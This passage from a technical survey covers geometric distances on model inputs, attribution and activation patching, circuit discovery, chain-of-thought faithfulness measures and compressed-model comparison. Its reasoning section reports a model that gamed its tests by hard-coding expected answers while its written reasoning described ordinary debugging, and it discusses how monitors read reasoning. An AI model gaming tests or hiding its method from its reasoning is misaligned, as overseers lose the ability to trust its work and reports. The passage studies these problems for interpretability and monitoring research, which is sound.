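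An input can move far without changing the output if its direction of movement lies in the kernel at every point. Here, the parabola y = −x²/2 is such a path, and the gap is 0 all along it. Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*, call such a path a null curve because its length under the pullback metric is zero. They put two inputs in the same equivalence class if a null curve connects them, and they prove that all inputs in a class have the same output.

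Two inputs can also have the same output without belonging to the same class. The standard test function that Benfenati and Marta use as an illustration has bumps and hollows, so points with the same output lie on several separate loops. Any path from one loop to another passes through other outputs and therefore has positive length. A distance defined by paths measures how much the output changes along the way, so it can be large even when two inputs have identical outputs.

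The Benfenati and Marta algorithm traces a null curve by computing G at the current point, finding a direction in its kernel, taking a short step and repeating. It also checks that each new direction does not point backward. Errors build up because the algorithm follows a curve in straight steps. In the example, going from x = 0 to x = 2 in two steps leaves the gap at 1.0, and taking twenty steps leaves it at 0.1. The theory assumes smooth layers, which excludes the common ReLU function because it has a sharp corner. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024) extends the theory to piecewise differentiable layers.

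In *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) applied the method to transformers. In one test, they used a BERT model that classifies hate speech. They moved the embeddings of chosen words for 1,000 steps within what should have been one equivalence class, converted the results back into real words and classified the new sentences. Some of these sentences received a different label, though the probability of the original label stayed higher than when the researchers deliberately moved out of the class. Invariance that is exact for embeddings was only approximate for actual text, which is unsurprising given the finite steps and the jump from an arbitrary embedding to the nearest word.

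A deeper obstacle is that real prompts are isolated points in embedding space, so there is no particular reason to expect a null curve through one to pass through another. Picozzi also cites results showing that transformers almost surely give different prompts different hidden states, and that much of a prompt can be reconstructed from a single next-token distribution. If so, very few pairs of real prompts will have exactly the same output, and a useful definition of prompt invariance needs an equivalence margin.

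### Inputs that only the model treats as the same

Vision researchers had already found that invariance can be a fault. They call stimuli "metamers" when they differ physically but look the same to an observer, such as two mixtures of light that people see as one color. Neural networks also treat some different inputs as the same, and people can often tell these metamers apart at a glance.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built image classifiers that could run backwards, from output to image. They could then combine the logits from one picture with the remaining information from another, producing an image that resembled the second picture but had exactly the logits of the first. The content changed completely without changing the classifier's answer, whereas most work on adversarial examples had looked for tiny changes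 that alter the answer.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated model metamers, which are images and sounds that produce nearly the same activations as a natural example at a chosen stage of a network. When the metamers matched a late stage, people often could not recognize them. Changes to the models made the metamers more recognizable to people, but people still recognized them less reliably than the models did. Metamers that people failed to recognize also tended to be unrecognizable to other models, which suggests that each network had some invariances of its own that the task did not require.

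A language model could also be too invariant. A test of prompt invariance that uses only paraphrases would give a perfect score to a model whose output did not depend on the prompt. To catch this, the test also needs pairs of prompts that differ in meaning, such as a request to block a card and a request to unblock it.

### Measurements inside the network

The same construction works for activations, the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers. δ is then a change to an activation, and J covers only the layers after it. Euclidean distance is hard to justify here because, as Picozzi points out, one could stretch a layer's activations in some directions and have the next layer undo the stretching. This would change the Euclidean distances between activations without changing any output. The pullback metric avoids this because it measures each change by its effect on the output.

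To test how well the second-order formula predicts real changes, Picozzi slightly altered activations in 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and objective, the measured KL ranged from 0.95 to 1.22 times the prediction, with a median ratio of 1.000. The formula is evidently reliable for small enough changes, though this leaves open how small they have to be.

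Wang and colleagues measured how unevenly the effect is spread over directions using an effective rank, which equals the number of dimensions if every direction matters equally and 1 if a single direction accounts for the whole effect. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the median was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, with 4,096 dimensions, it was between 3 and 6. The approximation for these larger models kept only 50 directions, which limited the effective rank to 50, but the values were far below that limit. Most of the remaining directions have very small effects, so they are not in the exact kernel, and a large enough step along them could still matter.

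They then used the metric for activation steering, which means adding a vector to an activation to change what the model writes. They tried to make a particular verb form more likely, such as "runs" instead of "run", while disturbing other predictions as little as possible. To isolate the metric's effect, they ran the same procedure with Euclidean geometry and compared the two at the same probability of the target form. The Euclidean version caused a median of 1.3 times as much unwanted KL in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as much in Qwen3-8B. For the two larger models, these figures cover early and middle layers, and the difference was no longer significant at the deepest layer tested.

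This is decent evidence that the metric helps in practice, although the comparison used KL, which is the quantity the metric approximates. Comparing by logit distance or by the quality of the finished text might have given a different result. The metric can also work when the steps aren't tiny. In a synthetic model where Wang and colleagues could compute the best direction exactly, the metric gave almost the same direction even when typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than the range in which they could guarantee that the KL formula holds.

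Picozzi also tested whether inputs that are similar for one model are similar for others. For each of ten models, Picozzi measured the Fisher-Rao distance (the shortest Fisher length between two distributions) between the next-token distributions for every pair of texts in a set. The rankings of these distances were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.88 between pairs of models, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. Texts that were close together for one model therefore tended to be close together for the others, even where the models' next-token predictions differed.

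### Testing the distance on reworded prompts

Cavanagh and colleagues tested whether a pullback metric can rank rewordings by how much they change a model's reply. They took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 variants of each by replacing one token with a close neighbor in the model's embedding space. Each message and its variants made 51 prompts, or 1,275 pairs. For each pair, they compared several distances with the symmetric KL divergence (the average of KL in both directions) between the two next-token distributions. They used Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2-small.

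A pullback metric describes a single point, so comparing two prompts requires choosing where to evaluate it. Three methods were tested. The first used one prompt, the second averaged over both, and the third added up lengths along the straight line between their embeddings, using six evaluation points. The table gives the average rank correlation with symmetric KL within a family, where 1 means the rankings match exactly.

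| Distance between prompts | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2-small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher pullback at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher pullback averaged over both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Euclidean pullback along the line | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Fisher pullback along the line | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Most of the improvement comes from following the line, and much less from choosing Fisher information over a Euclidean measure of the output. This fits the parabola example, since the metric can change a lot between two points. Halfway along the line, the metric was typically about 1.6 times as large as at the ends for Qwen3-0.6B and about four times as large for GPT-2-small. The embeddings at the midpoint do not belong to any real token, and both models were more sensitive to them than to ordinary text.

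The figure of 0.84 comes from a comparison with KL divergence, which the Fisher metric itself approximates for small changes. It therefore shows that small local lengths add up to a good estimate of a larger change in KL, but not that KL is the right way to measure whether a customer would notice a difference. The experiment also covers only the next token, which for Qwen3-0.6B is the first token of the reply. Replies with opposite meanings can share a first token, as "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" do, while replies that open differently, with "Sure" or "Certainly", might give the same instructions.

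The best version has little use as a forecasting tool, as Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge. It requires running the model on the edited prompt and at several points between the two prompts, when one ordinary run on each prompt would give the exact KL. Only the version that uses the original prompt alone could save computation. When they used it to rank the 50 edits of each message, it reached 0.35 on GPT-2-small, against 0.06 for Euclidean distance. On Qwen3-0.6B it reached 0.22, about the same as the 0.21 for Euclidean distance. The method also needs prompts with equal numbers of tokens that correspond position by position, which rules out most natural paraphrases.

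The edits that changed the output most were often ones that should have changed it. On Qwen3-0.6B, changes to function words such as "in", "my" and "you" had about twice the median effect of changes to word endings. In the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down", replacing "you" with the French "Vous" had the largest effect of all 50 edits, because the model answered in French. This was arguably correct, since the system prompt required replies in the customer's language.

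### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring

Most reports that language models are sensitive to wording rely on task scores. *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, notes that standard benchmarks focus on measures such as exact match and neglect sensitivity, even though users would generally prefer the steadier of two equally accurate models. It describes an earlier approach that collects responses to several versions of a prompt and computes the variation ratio, the share of responses that differ from the most common one. This ratio depends on how the tester decides whether two responses differ.

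*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from this comparison. The study tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format but not the question. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method picks the option the model assigns the highest likelihood. For open questions, a program typically extracts the answer and matches it against the expected one. The study compared these methods with a judge, a second language model that read the full response and decided whether it meant the same as the correct answer.

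On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the conventional score for Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. With the judge, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 percentage points to about half a point. Model rankings also became more consistent. The table shows the average correlation between rankings from different templates, and the share of questions on which human annotators found one model's answers all correct or all incorrect.

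| Benchmark | Ranking correlation, conventional scoring | Ranking correlation, judge | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

The correlations for the first three benchmarks cover four open models, and those for MATH cover all seven. MATH's conventional scoring program can recognize that two differently written expressions are equal, and it gave rankings as stable as the judge's. Rigid matching therefore seems to have caused much of the instability on the other benchmarks, and a language-model judge is only one way to fix it.

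Two checks suggest that the judge's leniency or quirks don't explain the results. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge when they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and human annotators' decisions closely matched the judge's. For these templates and models, the evidence that conventional scoring exaggerated sensitivity is strong.

The last column supports a weaker conclusion than the title suggests. On MATH, the ranking of models hardly depended on the template, yet the answers to 32% of the questions switched between correct and incorrect at least once. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answers to 48% did. Across all six benchmarks, 73% never switched. Requiring all 12 templates to agree is a demanding test, and 73% is the expected share if each template independently had a 2.6% chance of producing an unusual result.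 That rate is low enough for comparing models by their average scores, but it may be too high for someone who runs each question once and acts on the answer.

Correctness also leaves out most of what a response contains. In the bank example, a judge who checked only whether the reply dealt with the stolen card could mark the English and French versions the same, while symmetric KL ranked that edit the most disruptive of the fifty. A bank that wanted its replies to stay in English would need to test for the language directly.

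## How the output measure changes what gets credit for a model's behavior

Attribution methods score how much each part of a language model or its text contributed to an output. A part can be a word in the prompt, a component inside the network, or a step in the model's written reasoning. To compute the scores, a researcher must first reduce the output to a single number, such as the probability of one token or the KL divergence from the model's normal output. A part's score is then either a derivative (how fast the number changes when the part changes slightly) or a difference (how much the number changes when the researcher replaces the part). Because different numbers measure different aspects of the output, researchers who choose different ones can credit different parts for the same output.

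### Input tokens

Suppose a prompt contains the words "capital" and "France", and the model chooses only between "Paris" and "London". The word "capital" raises both logits by 3, while "France" raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 and does not change that of "London". If we are explaining the logit of "Paris", "capital" gets 3 points of credit and "France" gets 2. If we are explaining the probability of "Paris", "France" gets all the credit, because "capital" raises both logits equally. Both results are correct, but the first explains why "Paris" has a high logit, and the second explains why the model prefers it to "London".

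Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured how much the choice of output measure matters in OLMoE-1B-7B as it answered 120 questions from a public question-answering set. For each generated token, Nguyen ranked the prompt tokens separately by how much they contributed to that token's logit, log-probability and probability, keeping the model, prompt and attribution method the same.

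| Quantities compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The lowest agreement is between log-probability and probability, which may seem odd because each is a simple function of the other. The three derivatives help to explain it. If y is the generated token, z the logits, p the probabilities and x one of the input numbers, they are:

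- logit: ∂z_y/∂x
- log-probability: ∂z_y/∂x − Σ p_v ∂z_v/∂x
- probability: p_y (∂z_y/∂x − Σ p_v ∂z_v/∂x)

The sums run over all tokens v. The second formula subtracts the probability-weighted average effect on all the logits, which is why "capital" lost its credit in the example. The third multiplies the second by the probability of the generated token. At any one input, this factor is the same for every prompt token, so the plain derivatives of log-probability and probability would rank the prompt tokens identically.

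Nguyen, however, used integrated gradients, a method that adds up derivatives along a path. The path starts from a baseline, here an input whose embeddings are all zero, and runs in a straight line to the real input. The score of input number i is

A_i = (x_i − x_i⁰) × the average of ∂F/∂x_i along the path

where F is the quantity to explain and x⁰ is the baseline. The probability of the generated token changes along the path, so the extra factor gives some stretches more weight than others. Suppose that one word does its work early and raises the probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, and another does its work late and raises it from 0.01 to 0.5. In log-probability the first word contributes 4.6 and the second 3.9. In probability the first contributes 0.01 and the second 0.49.

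Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error. In theory, the scores add up to the total change in F between the baseline and the real input. In a test on 60 of the questions, their sum was typically off by about half, even with 200 steps along the path. OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, and this selection can change abruptly between steps, which derivatives do not capture. The rankings were still informative. When Nguyen removed tokens in the order of their logit scores, the logit fell faster than with random orders for 91% of the generated tokens.

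Nguyen wants researchers to state five choices, including the output measure and which tokens may receive credit. When the model's own earlier output was eligible, it received 29% of the total, slightly more than the user's question at 25%. Holding that output fixed and dividing the credit among prompt tokens alone changed those tokens' ranking about as much as changing the measure did, with a correlation of 0.63. Credit given to earlier output could easily mislead someone investigating a false statement in a summary. The words just before the false one may get most of the credit because they help predict it, but that doesn't reveal much about which passage of the source document caused the error.

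Nguyen also recommends testing an attribution with the same output measure used to compute it. If a ranking of tokens explains a logit, the test should remove the top tokens and check whether the logit falls. A test based on probability could reject a ranking that is correct for the logit.

### Components inside the network

To find out which internal components matter, researchers often use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure in three runs:

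1. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations.
2. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation copied from the clean run.

If the patch moves the answer from "Rome" back toward "Paris", the component probably carries information about which building the prompt named. The researcher repeats the third run for every component and compares the results.

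How much credit a component gets depends on how the researcher measures the change in the model's output. Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers. The gap (the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome") is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. The table shows how much of the clean behavior three patches restore by each measure, where 0% is the corrupted run and 100% is the clean run. KL is measured from the clean run's distribution.

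| Gap after patching | Logit difference | Probability of "Paris" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25% | 10% | 48% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 98% |

The strongest patch gets three times as much credit as the weakest by logit difference, eight to nine times as much by probability, and about twice as much by KL divergence. Probability changes fastest when the two answers are about equally likely, so a patch that stops short of that point gets little credit. KL is largest when the patched model almost rules out the clean answer, so the first part of the recovery reduces it most.

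Zhang and Nanda found a similar contrast in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Meng and colleagues had suggested that models recall facts mainly while processing the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda tested this on 145 pairs of factual prompts by patching MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token position separately, in groups of five neighboring layers. They then divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

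| How the prompt was corrupted | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the subject for a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding random noise to the subject's embeddings | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With swapped subjects, the last token looks dominant when measured by probability but only slightly ahead when measured by logit difference. With noise, the position that appears to matter more depends on the measure. In the first table, probability exaggerates the lead of the patches that come closest to restoring the answer. This may explain the differences, but Zhang and Nanda did not test this explanation.

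The measure mattered much less than the corruption when Zhang and Nanda patched only the last subject token. With both probability and logit difference, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but swapped subjects did not. The peak with noise was two to five times as high as with swapped subjects, so a researcher who changed only the output measure would have missed the larger source of disagreement.

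#### Components that make the answer worse

Some components push the model away from the right answer, and measuring the output by probability can miss them. For example, GPT-2 small tends to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", but two of its attention heads, the components that move information between token positions, make "Mary" less likely.

When Zhang and Nanda corrupted these prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", the average probability of the original answer fell to 0.03. Since a probability cannot be negative, patching in a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as important if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a drop of at least 0.027. One of the two harmful heads caused a drop of 0.022 and did not qualify. When they replaced all the names with unrelated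 ones, the probability of the original answer was only 0.0005 before patching, and neither head qualified. Logit difference identified both heads each time because it has no lower limit.

Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend logit difference over probability. They also like that it cancels out components that raise the logits of all names equally. This is useful for studying why the model writes "Mary" rather than "John", but it leaves out components that explain why the model writes a name at all. KL is computed over the whole next-token distribution, so it includes the effects of components that favor one name and components that raise all names, but doesn't separate them.

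### Why KL can give every component a score of zero

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component or connection. Even GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP blocks. Attribution patching is a faster method that estimates all the effects together. It takes the derivative of the output measure F with respect to each activation a, and multiplies it by the difference between the corrupted and clean activations:

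estimated effect = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂F/∂a

Attribution patching takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, which computes all the derivatives at once for the unmodified clean run (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*).

If F is the KL divergence from the clean run's output, the method fails completely. Let p be the clean distribution and p′ the distribution after a change. The derivative of KL(p‖p′) with respect to the logit of token v is p′_v − p_v. In the clean run nothing has changed yet, so p′ equals p and every derivative is zero. Every component then gets a score of zero, including those whose removal would destroy the answer. KL is at its minimum there, and a curve is flat at the bottom. (The first term that isn't zero is the second-order one, which Fisher information gives.)

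Suppose that corrupting one component lowers the logit gap between "Paris" and "Rome" from 4 to 2. KL rises from 0 to 0.073, but its slope at a gap of 4 is 0, so the estimated change is also 0. Probability has the same problem to a lesser degree. If corrupting another component would lower the gap from 4 to −4, the probability of "Paris" would drop by 0.96, but the estimate from its slope at a gap of 4 is a drop of only 0.14. Logit difference has the same slope everywhere in this example, so its estimate is exact.

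Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using task metrics such as logit difference. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) solved it with integrated gradients. This method blends the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, computes the derivatives for each blend and averages them. Most of the blends give an output that differs from the clean one, so the derivatives of KL are no longer zero. In the example, averaging the slopes at gaps of 2.4, 2.8, 3.2, 3.6 and 4 gives an estimated KL of 0.054. This is still below the true 0.073, but more steps would bring it closer. Hanna and colleagues also used five steps, which they found to be enough in practice.

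Attribution estimates can be inaccurate even when the derivatives are not zero. Syed and colleagues compared attribution patching with real patching on one small model, using a task metric, and found that the estimated effects explained only 27% of the variation in the real ones. Hanna and colleagues found that integrated gradients did not consistently reduce the total estimation error, though the method was better at ranking the most important connections near the top. A fast attribution score is therefore best used to decide which components to test by real patching.

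### Circuits that do better than the model

Researchers use these scores to find circuits, which are small parts of a network that can perform a task while everything outside them runs on corrupted activations. A circuit is useful as an explanation only if it behaves like the full network, so researchers compare the two, using the full network as the reference model. The comparison requires a behavioral distance or a task score, and the choice affects which components are included in the circuit.

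*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts with the full network and works backward from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the corrupted activation and checks how much the KL divergence from the full model's output increases. If the increase is below a fixed threshold, it permanently removes the connection.

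They preferred KL because an algorithm can over-optimize a task metric. An algorithm that keeps only what increases the logit difference will remove the heads that make "Mary" less likely, and the resulting circuit will do the task better than the model it is supposed to explain. In their experiments, some small circuits had logit differences above 15 on the name task, while the full model's was only about 4. By KL, such a circuit is a poor match because it is much more confident than the model.

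Conmy and colleagues tried to fix this by penalizing any departure from the full model's logit difference, whether up or down, but found this unstable. Once a circuit has overshot the target, removing a useful component brings the score closer to it, so the algorithm discards components it would otherwise have kept. The result then depends on the order in which the algorithm tests the connections.

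The researchers compared the measures by checking how well each one recovered circuits that people had already found by hand. One test used the name task. In the others, the models had to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, or choose the right variable name in a piece of code's documentation. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), where 1 means the algorithm perfectly separates the circuit's connections from the rest and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table covers ACDC and subnetwork probing, an older method that learns which components to keep.

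| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task metric | Subnetwork probing, KL | Subnetwork probing, task metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable name | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Later year | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Indirect object ("Mary") | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

On the variable-name task, KL and the task metric gave similar results. On the later-years task, ACDC worked only with KL, while subnetwork probing performed almost the same with either measure. The advantage of KL therefore seems to depend on the algorithm and the task. The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard, as Conmy and colleagues acknowledge, because the people who found them may have missed important connections or included unnecessary ones.

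KL did not fully solve the problem of harmful components either. On the name task, ACDC with KL found the two harmful heads only when the threshold was very low, and the circuit then also contained many heads that earlier researchers had not identified as part of it. With logit difference, ACDC did not find either harmful head at any threshold.

Hanna and colleagues tested a model on completing phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with the right category. A circuit they found with KL and integrated gradients recovered the model's full performance, which no circuit based on real patching scores did. They warned that the KL circuit might have done so by leaving out important components that hurt performance. Choosing components with KL doesn't rule this out if the final test is still a task score.

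#### Two scores for a circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, argue that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want the components that help with a task, while others want all the components that affect it, including harmful ones. The benchmark gives a separate score for each goal, and both start from the same ratio:

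f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is a logit difference between two answers, and "empty" means the network with every component corrupted. The ratio f is 0 if the circuit recovers nothing and 1 if it matches the full model. To avoid depending on one circuit size, the benchmark computes f for circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. The first score, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. The second, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

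Suppose one method finds circuits with f = 1.3 at nearly every size and another finds circuits with f = 0.9. The first method ranks higher on performance, but the second ranks higher on distance because its circuits are only 0.1 away from the full model's f of 1, compared with 0.3 for the first.

The same methods often did well on both scores. The input-blending version of attribution patching with integrated gradients had the best average on each. A method that learns which connections to keep was competitive on distance but less so on performance. This is expected, because it is trained to preserve the model's behavior.

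Even a distance of zero doesn't show that a circuit matches the model's full output, because both scores use only the logits of two answers. A circuit could reproduce the gap between "Mary" and "John" exactly and still give most of its probability to "the", which KL would detect. Mueller and colleagues accept that no metric m is perfect and say that the choice of metric, like the choice of corrupted prompt, helps define the task.

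### Steps in written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to catch bad behavior by reading it. This works only if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe a model that was trained to repair faulty programs and rewarded for passing a few visible tests. It learned to write programs that just listed the expected answers to those tests, but its written reasoning almost never mentioned this and described ordinary debugging instead.

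One way to check whether reasoning matters is to measure how much each step changes the final answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues proposed such a measure in *Thought Anchors* (2025). As Du, Hoyle and colleagues explain in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a step's importance is the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers just before and just after it. A researcher estimates each distribution by stopping the reasoning at that point, letting the model finish many times and counting the answers.

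Du and colleagues object that KL does not show whether a step moves the model toward the right answer or away from it, and that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate KL. They prefer advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning that equals the probability of reaching a chosen outcome after the step minus the probability before it. If the outcome is a correct answer, the advantage is the change in expected accuracy.

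An invented example illustrates both objections. Before each of three possible steps, the model gives the correct answer A with probability 0.50 and the wrong answers B and C with probabilities 0.45 and 0.05. KL is measured from the distribution after the step to the distribution before it.

| Step | A after | B after | C after | KL | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the two wrong answers | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0 |
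| Makes A more likely | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.13 | +0.25 |
| Makes A less likely | 0.25 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.13 | −0.25 |

Measured by KL, the swap is almost seven times as important as the step that raises accuracy by 25 points, even though the swap doesn't change accuracy. KL also gives the helpful step and the harmful step the same value. Total variation ranks the steps in the same order as KL (0.40 for the swap and 0.25 for each of the others), so the objection also applies to other distances between answer distributions.

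Whether a shift between wrong answers matters depends on the purpose. If B is a harmless mistake and C is an instruction to delete a customer's files, a safety team would care a lot about the swap. Advantage can detect it if the team chooses C as the outcome, since C's probability rises by 0.40. Du and colleagues mostly use a version they call self-advantage, where the outcome is the answer the model originally gave. KL doesn't require choosing an answer in advance, so an investigator could use it to find steps that had an effect, then look at the answers to see what changed.

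A necessary step can also have an advantage of zero. Suppose a capable model always evaluates a logical expression correctly. Working out one part of the expression may be essential, but the model was certain to do it, so the expected accuracy is the same before and after that step. KL between adjacent steps is zero for the same reason. Both measures show where the outcome changed, so they can miss steps that the answer depends on.

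#### When the model is almost certain

KL becomes hard to interpret when one answer has nearly all the probability. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.999 after reading its own reasoning, but either 0.01 or 0.0001 without it. A user would hardly notice the difference between those two cases, because the model would almost always give the same other answer in both. But KL is 4.6 in the first case and 9.2 in the second.

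KL is also hard to estimate from a limited number of answers. Du and colleagues let the model finish 50 times from each point. If one of the 50 answers after a step never appeared before it, the estimated KL of the answers after the step relative to those before it is infinite, or depends on the small number the researcher substitutes for the zero. If that number is one in a million, the single answer adds 0.20 to the KL, which is more than the entire KL of the step that raised accuracy by 25 points. An advantage estimated from 50 answers is noisy too, since the probability at each point has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, but one stray answer can change either probability by only 2 points.

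Jia and colleagues encountered the instability in a related measure that covers the reasoning as a whole. They prevent the model from drawing directly on the prompt when it writes its answer, so it must rely on the reasoning alone, and compute the KL divergence from the normal answer distribution. A large value is supposed to indicate a shortcut from prompt to answer that bypasses the reasoning. In the model trained on program repair, the value depended strongly on how certain the model was, though it did not rise or fall steadily with certainty, so it was partly measuring certainty.

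They found that a measure based on derivatives behaved more smoothly. It computes how sensitive the log-probability of the answer is to each token, and reports the prompt's share of the total. The second of Nguyen's three derivatives suggests a possible reason. With two possible answers, every sensitivity contains the factor one minus the probability of the answer. This factor shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain, but it cancels when we divide the prompt's sum of sensitivities by the total.

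A second KL measure had a more serious problem. It blocks the model's access to its reasoning rather than to the prompt, and a large value is meant to indicate that the model needed the reasoning. Jia and colleagues tested it on difficult science questions with a hint added to the prompt, using only cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54%. The KL measure scored DeepSeek higher, while the derivative measures scored Qwen higher.

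This result counts against using the KL measure alone to rank models by how openly they reason, but it comes from only two models. The judges also checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, not whether the model needed the reasoning. Blocking the reasoning leaves the hint in the prompt, so a model that openly follows hints could still give the same answer and get a low KL. The KL measure may therefore correctly show whether the model needed the reasoning, but this matters less for monitoring than whether the reasoning mentions the hint. On another task, where models learned arithmetic with hints, the KL measure of shortcuts mostly agreed with the derivative measure about which training methods made the reasoning more faithful.

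*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) proposes keeping the KL total and dividing it up. It separates the part it counts as faithful from the part that depends on earlier text in ways the meaning of the reasoning does not support, and reports each as a share of the total. It also separates steps that reach the answer from those that do not. Shares make long and short pieces of reasoning easier to compare, but they don't show whether the information pushed the model toward a correct answer.

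#### What this means for monitoring

Du and colleagues used advantage to test whether language models can identify from the text which steps matter. In one solution to a geometry problem, two steps began in almost the same way, with a remark that the model might have made an error. The first step left the probability of the model's eventual answer unchanged, while the second found a wrong sign and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

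A step counted as consequential if it clearly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Fewer than 2% of steps qualified in the main set of mathematics solutions, which a small Qwen model had written with its extended reasoning mode turned off. Other language models then tried to find these steps by reading the text. The best scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10% to 20% on solutions with right ones.

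In another test, the small Qwen model used its extended reasoning mode to judge who was at fault in everyday disputes. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested a verdict, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. In most of the hinted responses, the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began, so even reasoning that looked thorough could have no effect on it.

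Written reasoning can be useful to a monitor even when the advantage is low. If a model writes that it plans to cheat and then cheats, the text is a warning even if the model would have cheated without writing it. A monitor who wants only such warnings doesn't need a measure of importance. But a developer who claims that the visible steps produced the answer needs evidence that changing those steps would change it, and has to specify whether "change" means a different answer, lower accuracy or a larger KL.

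## Comparing a compressed model with its original

The developer of a compressed model wants it to respond as the original would, while taking up less memory and often running faster. The two main compression methods are quantization and pruning.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Large models usually come with 16-bit weights, and reducing these to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values for each weight. Suppose a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 1.2. The software can place 16 evenly spaced values across that range, 0.133 apart, and round each weight to the nearest one. A simpler "symmetric" grid is centered on zero, so it runs from −1.2 to 1.2 with gaps of 0.16, and its rounding errors are 20% larger. Uniform schemes use the same number of bits throughout the model, while mixed schemes give more bits to the layers most sensitive to rounding.

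Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole layers. Magnitude pruning zeroes the smallest weights. A method called Wanda also considers how large each weight's inputs tend to be.

### Changed answers behind equal scores

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues proposed that compression researchers report KL divergence and flips (here, changes in correctness) alongside accuracy. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, the two distances ranked compressed models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.981.

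Accuracy can stay level after compression because a model is less confident in its wrong answers, and they change more often than its right ones. For Llama-2-70B, the average gap in probability between the top two options was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. The flip count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which matter if some mistakes are worse than others. Including them would have raised the count by 43% on MMLU.

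*Accuracy is Not Enough* also measured total variation (TV). The table compares two kinds of 4-bit quantization that produce files of similar size. A flip is again a change in correctness, and TV is computed for the token right after the question.

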